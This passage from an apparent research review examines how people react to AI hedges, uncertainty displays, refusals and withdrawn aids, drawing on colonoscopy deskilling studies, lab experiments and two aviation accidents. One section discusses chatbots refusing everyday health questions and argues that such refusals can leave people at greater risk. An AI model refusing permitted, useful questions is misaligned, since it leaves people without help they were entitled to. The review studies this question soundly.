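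People's confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they had decided well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. The disclaimer was the only method where people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was bad than when it was good.

### A 2026 test of more detailed warnings

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show people which part of an answer is doubtful. Each of 192 people without medical jobs answered eight medical questions with an AI's help. Half of the AI's answers were right. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

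| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty. Those who saw a score for each step checked less, opening links from the AI's answer on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent in the group without uncertainty scores, and searching the web on 25 per cent, compared with 34 per cent. They also became less confident in their own answers.

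Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step scores let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. But people may treat these scores, or any other detailed account of what an AI does not know, as a substitute for checking. A plain "I'm not sure" leaves the user with a problem to solve. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people said they had searched the internet themselves for 34 per cent of answers with a first-person hedge and 23 per cent of those without.

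The result for highlighted words also seems to conflict with that of Bo and colleagues, whose highlighting tended to make people follow the AI less. Bo and colleagues had people commit to an answer first, so they had an answer of their own to keep when they saw red words. The people in the 2026 experiment had no such answer, and may have taken the many unhighlighted words as confirmed. Neither study tested these explanations. The designs in the 2026 experiment also differed in how they estimated and displayed uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences between groups.

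Although this experiment is recent, its answers came from gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. None of the three experiments on decisions used a model that was current in 2026. The models' age matters less here than in a test of the models themselves, because the researchers fixed how often the advice was right. But people's habits may have changed as chatbots have improved. Someone who has had a year of good answers may take a hedge more seriously because it is rare, or may have stopped reading hedges.

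### What people do after a refusal

When a chatbot refuses to answer, a person can ask a professional, rephrase the question, turn to a worse source or give up. None of the experiments above measured which option people choose when they have a real question about their health, their legal position or a crisis. Kim and colleagues, and Villavicencio and colleagues, recorded whether people searched the web or opened links, but the questions were not about the participants' own lives, and the AI always gave an answer.

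An older experiment on shopping comes closest to measuring the next step. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people compared cars using an AI search tool that listed a very small cargo space for a large SUV. Few people questioned the figure when it appeared without a warning, but they were more likely to send a follow-up query when a colour marked it as uncertain. The warning led people to check because it pointed to one figure they could easily ask about, whereas a refusal gives them much less information about what to check.

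Zheng and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to keep using each chatbot. The average was 2.51 out of 7 after a flat refusal and 4.28 after partial compliance. These ratings suggest that refusals drive people away, but they don't show where people go instead, which determines whether the refusal did any good. Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell 100 people whether they can combine warfarin and ibuprofen. If 60 of them ask a pharmacist, who warns them against it, and half of the other 40 take both, the refusal leaves 20 people at risk. If only 10 ask the pharmacist and half of the rest take both, 45 people are at risk, though the ratings could be the same in both cases.

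Researchers could measure how people respond to refusals, hedges and partial answers to everyday questions by following up with users and recording whom they consulted next and what they decided. It would be hard to justify randomly assigning a refusal to someone in a mental health crisis. But when a company changes what its chatbot will discuss, researchers could compare how many users contact a helpline, a doctor or a lawyer before and after the change.

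## Before-and-after studies of people whose aid was taken away

When a hospital switches off an AI tool, its users lose help with every case, perhaps after months of working with it, whereas a chatbot that refuses one question may well answer the next. Two studies of bowel examinations compared doctors' unaided performance before and after they had used AI. Several recent laboratory experiments compared people who had just lost an AI's help with people who never had it.

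### Why more help may lead to a bigger fall

Engineers can automate a task to different degrees. Medical software might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the treatment through an infusion pump. Human-factors researchers expect more automation to improve performance while the aid works but worsen it when the aid fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

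Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), summarise the main evidence, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch led in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the aids in each experiment by how much they did, ranked the results in the same way, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. If there are no ties, this correlation is

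τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and the more an aid did for people, the worse they do after it breaks down. Ranking the aids by how much they did and by how well people do after the breakdown then puts all three pairs in opposite orders, so τ is −1.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation | p-value |
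|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the aid breaks down | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | −0.29 | 0.05 |

Of these measures, performance after a breakdown is the closest to performance after a withdrawal, because participants had to do the task by hand after a period of reliable help. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured it. Five found worse performance with more automation, and four did not.

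The correlations also do not show how large the losses were. An experiment in which operators missed 2 per cent more faults would count as much as one in which they missed 40 per cent more, if both differences were statistically significant.

The trade-off appeared much steeper in six experiments comparing aids that inform people with aids that choose an action for them. The average correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But judging by each experiment's published results, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and the same Berlin group ran both. This is weak evidence for the advice to let a tool inform people but not decide for them.

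Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews ran test procedures by hand or with software that did varying amounts of the work. Crews with more automation handled faults no worse than other crews and scored better on a measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect has little to offer designers of complex systems. They had argued in an earlier paper that simple and complex systems differ in kind, which would make it risky to generalise from student experiments.

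Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear experiment tested the failure of a valve in the plant, while the software guiding the crews kept working, so it would not be surprising if better software helped. They add that eight crews per condition may be too few to detect a difference, and that the operators reported feeling less involved when the software did more. They concede that their meta-analysis lacked professionals in complex settings, and say it is still unclear whether the effect occurs there.

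The reply is convincing on the main point, that the experiment can't show how crews would have managed without the software because it never stopped. But this doesn't make the evidence from students any more applicable to professionals. To learn how professionals respond, researchers need to observe experienced people who lose an aid at work.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. When endoscopists find adenomas in more of their patients, fewer of those patients later develop bowel cancer. Computer-aided detection, which is also used for mammograms, draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp.

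Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced an AI system. They looked only at the 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of those done before the system was introduced and 22.4 per cent of those done afterwards, when they were using AI for other patients.

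In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies during the study. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

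| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 2,120 | 1,154 |
| AI during the second measurement | In use for other patients | Removed | Removed |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma | A polyp of 5 mm or more | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
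| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The Polish doctors detected significantly less afterwards, while neither Norwegian group changed significantly.

The less experienced Norwegian doctors seem to have improved, from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but their odds ratio is almost exactly 1. The two results differ because the doctors who found the most polyps did more of the later colonoscopies. After the AI was gone, one doctor did only 14 and another did 132. If each doctor had kept the detection rate they had before AI, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8 per cent. The odds ratio allows for this by comparing each doctor's results with their own earlier ones.

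### How far the two studies disagree

The Norwegian result is compatible with a moderate loss. If experienced doctors start at a detection rate of 28.3 per cent, the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.76 to 1.12) corresponds to rates of about 23 to 31 per cent after the aid is removed. The doctors could therefore have lost about five detections per 100 patients, close to the six per 100 lost in Poland, or gained about two. An odds ratio of 0.8, or about four fewer detections per 100 patients, is within both studies' intervals. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of 0.07, so chance could explain much of the disagreement.

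The true effects might also differ for several reasons. The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian ones ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If doctors who had got used to AI mainly overlooked tiny polyps, the Norwegian measure would not show it. Such a loss would also be less dangerous, because very small polyps rarely become cancerous. The Norwegian doctors estimated polyp sizes themselves, which adds error.

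Pedersen and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients. They suggest that exposure to AI weakens unassisted detection temporarily and that doctors recover once the AI is gone. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between two groups of doctors in different countries. Neither study measured the same doctors both while they alternated between working with and without AI and after they stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after a clinic introduced it. If alternating alone caused the Polish loss, we might have expected a loss at that clinic too, although three years of extra practice could have hidden one.

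Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians had little benefit to lose. They found polyps in 28.3 per cent of patients before they had AI and 26.7 per cent while they had it, so the aid did not noticeably help them. Some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use the AI. Doctors who pay little attention to an aid should not do much worse without it. The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI, then returned roughly to its starting point afterwards. They are the better test of dependence because they benefited from the aid, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

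They were also still learning. Their colonoscopies after the AI's removal took place on average 17 months later than those before it, and the doctors might have been expected to improve in that time. An unchanged detection rate could therefore mean that they learned less than they would have without AI. But Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time on detection, and they cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after the first 300 colonoscopies.

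Differences between patients could have distorted both studies. After the AI's removal, the less experienced Norwegians saw older patients (median age 61, up from 56) and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease (15 per cent, down from 26). Both changes make polyps easier to find, so they may have hidden a small loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors' patients, the share who came for surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11.4 to 8.0 per cent. Doctors find polyps in these patients far more often, so this change alone would lower the detection rate by about 0.8 percentage points. The published odds ratios for the period after removal adjust for which doctor did the procedure but not for these differences between patients.

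In the Polish study, AI may have changed which patients had a colonoscopy without it. If doctors preferred to use AI when they expected to find something, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas, and detection would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Sánchez (2026) reviews this evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?* and treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs testing, because it comes from a single study without a control group. The Norwegian study has no control group either, and thirteen doctors is a small sample, however many patients they see. Between the first and last phases, three of the six experienced doctors got better and three got worse.

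These are still the most realistic studies of the question, because the patients were real and a missed polyp could become cancer. Together they suggest that experienced endoscopists are unlikely to have a large, lasting loss, but a moderate or temporary one remains possible.

### Removing AI help in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can include the control group that the colonoscopy studies lack. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some people access to GPT-5 while they solved a series of problems. The chatbot already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

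| Task (participants analysed) | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had lost the AI solved significantly fewer problems than people who had never had it. They also skipped more, although this difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

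The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. As a result, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they decided whom to exclude using a short test given before the AI was available. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

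Skipping can explain only part of the gap. If people who had lost the AI had correctly solved every extra problem they skipped, they would have recovered three of the missing six percentage points in the second experiment and about half of the gap in the other two. The rest comes from problems that people tried and got wrong.

The experiment shows that people who had used AI were less well prepared than people who had practised without it. Those without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 similar problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many of those with AI had let it solve the problems for them. The experiment does not show that AI made people worse than they were before, and they are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour.

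How people used the AI also seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent of participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group, which had no AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot. The few who did not use it at all solved 89 per cent, more than the control group, which suggests that stronger participants needed it less.

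Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found no such loss in the board game Othello. In their experiment, 111 people played the end of a game with help from GPT-5.5, and 100 played it without help. Those who had help finished with more discs (27.3 against 21.5 out of 64). Both groups then played two similar endgames alone, and the group that had used the AI finished with 0.25 more discs on average (95 per cent confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09).

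The interval rules out a loss of more than about half a disc, so at least these players were not noticeably worse off. The results may differ from those of the fraction experiments because of how much thinking people did while they had help. Li and colleagues instructed the chatbot to act as a coach, although it would give the best move on request, and they required players to send it at least five messages. They had also selected people who were good at writing prompts. Players who more often explained their reasoning to the chatbot did better later, and those who more often asked for the solution did worse, but these correlations may partly reflect how interested players were in the game.

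In both sets of experiments, people used AI for minutes and faced no serious consequences if they did badly without it. They could also skip a fraction problem more easily than a doctor could skip a patient. The experiments are good evidence that AI help can replace practice and may reduce effort, but they are a poor guide to how much skill a professional would lose after a year of using AI.

### When the aid stays but gets worse

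A tool can also become unreliable while people are still using it, for example because a hospital's patients change. Shaoshan Liu's *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Chong and colleagues in which 100 people solved 30 chess problems. They chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time in the first 20 problems and 20 per cent in the last ten.

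| Problems | AI correct | Good final choices |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21 to 25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26 to 30 | 20% | 32.8% |

In the first five problems after the change, people chose about as badly as if they had followed every suggestion. They then recovered about a quarter of what they had lost. Of the 48 people who had done well enough at the start for a fair comparison, only four returned to 90 per cent of their earlier level in the last five problems.

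The moves people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion did not show this drop. The players could still play as well as before, but they kept replacing their own choices with worse ones. Someone who evaluated only the final choices might have wrongly concluded that the players had lost their skill.

This experiment made the aid unreliable instead of removing it, so users had to notice the change and stop following its advice. If the chess AI had switched off after the 20th problem, they would have been left with their own first choices. But its designers could only have switched it off for that reason if they knew it was failing. Ten chess problems with no serious stakes also do not show how quickly a doctor would notice that an aid had become unreliable.

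### Lost skill, reduced effort and habits of attention

People could do worse without an aid because they have lost a skill, make less effort, or have learned to direct their attention in a way that works only with the aid. An endoscopist might forget what a flat polyp looks like. She might remember but hurry through the examination. Or she might concentrate on the middle of the screen because, for months, the aid drew a box whenever there was something at the edge.

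Her detection rate would fall under all three explanations, but it should do so over different periods. None of the studies measured these time courses directly, so the ones below are inferred from what each explanation assumes.

| Explanation | How fast it should develop | What should happen after the aid goes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Over months with little practice | Performance drops at once and recovers slowly with practice |
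| Reduced effort | Within minutes | Performance drops at once and recovers when people have a reason to try harder |
| Habits of attention | Over days or weeks of use | Performance is worst in the first cases and recovers as people relearn how to search |

Reduced effort, together with missed practice, best fits the results of the fraction experiments. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to see ordinary problem-solving as unusually slow and tiring, and that they also miss the chance to find out what they can do alone. The researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they do not know how long the effect lasts. A simple check would be to pay people for correct answers; if that closed the gap, the cause would be effort.

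Some evidence from colonoscopy supports an explanation based on habits of attention. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI. Someone who kept searching this way without AI would miss polyps at the edges of the picture. This could explain why doctors in Poland who alternated between working with and without AI did worse without it, while doctors in Norway who had stopped using it altogether did not. Reduced effort is harder to reconcile with the Norwegian data. Both groups of doctors spent longer examining the bowel when they had AI, although examination times were available only for patients who needed no biopsy or polyp removal.

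The Norwegian study is much stronger evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill than against a temporary one, because a lasting loss should have shown up throughout the months after removal. The experienced doctors did an average of 174 colonoscopies each after losing the AI. If a doctor's detection rate fell from 28 to 22 per cent for the first 30 of these and then returned to normal, her average over the whole period would be 27 per cent, almost the same as before. But about two of those first 30 patients would have left with a polyp that she would normally have found. Separate figures for the first few weeks after removal would show whether this happened.

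The right precaution depends on the explanation. If doctors lose skill through lack of practice, a hospital could have them work without the AI one day a week. But the Polish doctors were already switching between working with and without the AI, and if the trouble is a habit of attention, that switching may have kept the habit from fading. In that case, they might be safer with a few supervised sessions after the tool is gone for good, or with a reminder at the start of each unassisted examination to search the edges of the picture.

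## Accident investigations in which automated guidance stopped or was limited

After an accident, investigators can reconstruct what an automated aid did and how its users reacted. Researchers cannot put people in real danger to study this. The two aircraft accidents described here involved conventional automation that follows fixed rules, not machine learning. On one flight, guidance came and went within seconds as sensors failed and recovered. On the other, a collision alarm withheld its strongest alert because the aircraft was close to the ground.

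### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, the autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later.

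| What the crew saw or heard | What the system had stopped doing | What BEA found about the crew |
|---|---|---|
| An autopilot alarm and false speeds | Holding altitude and course | They did not connect the lost speeds with the procedure for them, and the flying pilot's inputs destabilised the aircraft |
| Messages about a change of control mode | Preventing a stall | They did not notice that a stall was approaching |
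| Guidance bars that vanished and returned | Calculating guidance while too few speed readings were valid | They never switched the bars off |
| A stall warning that stopped and restarted | Checking for a stall while all measured speeds were very low | They never recognised the stall |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. In normal flight, the A330's computers prevent this even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. When the measured speeds disagreed, the computers switched to a mode that lacked this protection but still had a stall warning. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot monitoring the instruments said that they had lost the speeds and mentioned the change of mode.

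Losing the automation did not in itself put the aircraft in immediate danger. BEA simulated the first minute and found that, if the pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but kept roughly the same pitch and altitude. Instead, he raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed.

### Guidance bars that returned with a new target

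A system called the flight director shows two bars on each pilot's main display that indicate how to steer. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is on the path the computers have calculated. If the computers have fewer than two valid sources of speed data, the bars disappear and a red flag replaces them. The bars return automatically once two sources have agreed again for about a second, but the autopilot stays off until a pilot presses a button.

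The bars on flight 447 disappeared and returned at least five times. Before the failure, they had guided the pilots to hold their cruising altitude. When they returned 21 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and from 42 to 95 seconds after the disconnection they indicated 1,400. The stall warning sounded for most of that time, so the pilot saw an instruction to climb while he heard a warning to lower the nose. BEA cites research showing that people tend to favour what they see when it conflicts with what they hear, and that under a heavy workload they may not register an alarm at all.

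AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) blames the bars more directly, but the timing only partly supports its headline. The pilot began to raise the nose when the bars either still showed level flight or had disappeared, so they are very unlikely to have prompted the climb. While the bars indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, his colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat. The bars more plausibly influenced him later, when he pulled back despite the stall warning, but even then nobody can be sure that he was following them. The flight recorder did not store the bars' positions, so BEA had to calculate them from other data.

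Airbus's procedure for unreliable speeds requires pilots to switch off the flight director. Doing so would have removed the conflicting instruction, but this crew never started the procedure.

### A stall warning that stopped as the stall got worse

The stall warning depends on sensors that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat these measurements as invalid and the warning cannot sound. This rule is meant to prevent false warnings when the airflow is too weak for a reliable measurement, but it also applies to an aircraft falling in a deep stall.

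The stall warning on flight 447 sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped just after the captain returned to the cockpit, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute and its angle of attack had passed 40 degrees. The aircraft was still stalled, but the measured speeds had become too low for the warning to work. About half a minute later, the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response. The measured speeds became valid again, and the warning restarted.

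The alarm was silent during the worst part of the stall and returned when the pilot lowered the nose, which could have helped. Anyone who took silence to mean safety, as users of a good alarm normally can, would have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the problem. The warning restarted ten times. The BEA found that two of these restarts coincided with the pilot raising the nose, but the recordings do not show whether he was reacting to the alarm.

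False speeds had probably also shortened the earliest stall warnings by raising the angle of attack at which the warning sounds. Two bursts of less than a second sounded within ten seconds of the autopilot's disconnection. BEA calculates that the second should have lasted about two seconds longer and that another should have followed. Such short bursts can easily seem like a fault. BEA reviewed accounts from other crews who had lost their speed readings and found that many had thought the stall warning inconsistent with their situation.

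According to Flying magazine, the BEA recommended clearer indications on flight instruments and a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds. Neither the guidance bars nor the stall warning on flight 447 had a confidence display like the one that helped pilots in the icing simulator.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) begins its probable cause with organisational failures at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to review the route or act on warnings. The report also cites the air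 traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to keep apart by sight.

Other causes were the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, an overloaded control tower, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. The helicopter was flying above the route's maximum altitude. The NTSB lists the limits of the two aircraft's alerting systems only as a contributing factor, so better alarms would have been the last safeguard against a danger that should not have arisen.

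The jet had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects other aircraft by exchanging signals with their transponders. Its traffic advisories announce "Traffic, traffic" and mark the other aircraft on a display, while its resolution advisories give an instruction, such as "Climb, climb". The helicopter had no such system, but its crew carried tablets that could show nearby aircraft.

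| Seconds before the collision | Alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | The helicopter crew's tablets could have warned of the jet | Their helmets could not play the sound, and Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets on these routes |
| 26 | A conflict alert began in the control tower | The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, but did not warn the jet's crew |
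| 19 | The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" | They did not discuss it, and saw the helicopter about one second before impact |
| None | The jet's TCAS could have given a resolution advisory | Its rules blocked this at low altitude |

The controller also told the helicopter's pilots to pass behind the jet, but one of them pressed a radio switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words.

### Advice limited by a fixed rule

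When an aircraft is descending, TCAS blocks all resolution advisories below about 900 feet above the ground. Below about 400 feet, it also silences traffic advisories and shows only yellow text. The jet's crew heard a traffic advisory at 448 feet, but it would have been silent if it had come about 50 feet lower.

A traffic advisory is partial advice, because it warns of an aircraft without giving instructions for avoiding it. In slides for its final meeting on the accident, NTSB (2026) notes that the airline had adopted FAA guidance that told pilots to look for the other aircraft but prohibited them from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone. The crew therefore had to find the helicopter before they could act, and the spoken alert did not indicate where to look. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft, decide what to do and change course.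 That left the crew about 6.5 seconds to find a dark helicopter against city lights during a demanding night approach.

The NTSB found that, without a resolution advisory, the crew did not know how serious the conflict was. It is less clear whether they took the lack of one as reassurance. On this type of jet, the display shows "TA ONLY" when resolution advisories are off, so it disclosed the limit, but the voice recording does not show how the crew interpreted that message.

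The rule is meant to prevent needless alerts. In early versions of the system, aircraft waiting to take off triggered resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Many transponders can now signal whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes these false alarms easier to avoid, but the altitude limits have not changed.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with different systems and limits. It counted near misses, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

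| Change | Reduction in the risk of a near miss |
|---|---|
| Allow TCAS to give resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| Replace TCAS with its successor, ACAS Xa, and allow them down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| Give the helicopter a version now in development, ACAS Xr, and leave the jet's limits alone | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa currently has the same altitude limits as TCAS, so installing it would not by itself have produced a resolution advisory, but it would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier. The NTSB recommended that the FAA evaluate lower limits for the new systems and, if they prove safe, require airlines to adopt them. It also recommended that alerts show pilots where to look.

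In the simulations, pilots obeyed every resolution advisory within five seconds, which may be optimistic close to a runway. The simulations also covered only this encounter, so they do not show how often lower limits would cause needless manoeuvres on other flights. The recommendation to evaluate the limits before changing them is therefore sensible.

### Why the two limits need different remedies

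In both accidents, a rule designed to prevent false alarms suppressed an alert when the danger was real. The designers had good reason to limit false alarms, which also make people less responsive to correct alerts. But a rule that blocks unreliable or unwelcome alerts can also block the rare alert that people most need.

The two limits differed in how well a crew could predict them. The altitude limit on TCAS is fixed, so pilots can learn it and the display can show when it applies. But knowing about the limit would not have helped the jet's crew decide whether to climb or turn. They needed either the missing instruction or more time to look, so better disclosure alone would have helped them little.

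The Air France crew's guidance depended on whether sensors agreed from one second to the next. The red flag showed that the bars had gone, but the pilots had to work out why, and whether to trust the bars when they came back. A better design might keep the bars off until a pilot selects them again, as already happens with the autopilot. A message such as "stall warning unavailable" would at least have let the crew distinguish a disabled alarm from a safe aircraft, although under such pressure they might have missed it.

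### What accident reports can and cannot show

Accident reports are valuable for uncovering sequences that experimenters are unlikely to think of testing, such as an alarm that stops when the danger increases and restarts when the user does the right thing. A single crash shows that such a sequence can happen, but not how often it does or how much the design contributed.

The main difficulty is that an accident has no comparison group. BEA came close to one by studying 13 other flights on which similar aircraft lost reliable speed readings. None of these crews appears to have applied the procedure for unreliable speeds or switched off the flight director, and a stall warning sounded on nine occasions. Yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits, and apart from deliberate descents, their altitudes varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

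These flights make it harder to blame the Air France crash on the unused procedure or the returning bars alone, because other crews had the same problems and survived. The steep climb is more likely to have set flight 447 apart. But the 13 flights are not a controlled comparison, since the failures varied in length and severity. BEA also left out a 2003 flight by the airline TAM because it had no report from the crew. On that flight, both pilots pulled the nose up after their speed readings failed, but they pushed it down firmly when the stall warning sounded.

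Hindsight makes it hard to judge what a crew should have understood. Investigators know that flight 447 was stalling, so the pilot's decision to pull back looks inexplicable, but the alarm was silent, the displays conflicted and he had seconds to decide. BEA tried to guard against hindsight by asking whether another crew would have responded the same way. Neither accident's crew survived to explain their thinking, and the recorders captured only some of what they saw.

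Investigators rarely examine flights on which a design does no harm. TCAS blocks resolution advisories below a set height whenever an equipped airliner comes in to land, and on nearly all of these flights the rule either makes no difference or spares the crew a needless alert. Suppose, using invented figures, that lowering the limit would prevent one collision in 100 million landings but cause a needless manoeuvre in one landing out of 10,000. Preventing that collision would then mean 10,000 needless manoeuvres close to the ground. If more than one of these ended in an equally deadly accident, the change would cause more deaths than it prevented. Regulators would need real figures to set the limit well, and they cannot get them from the report on a single collision.
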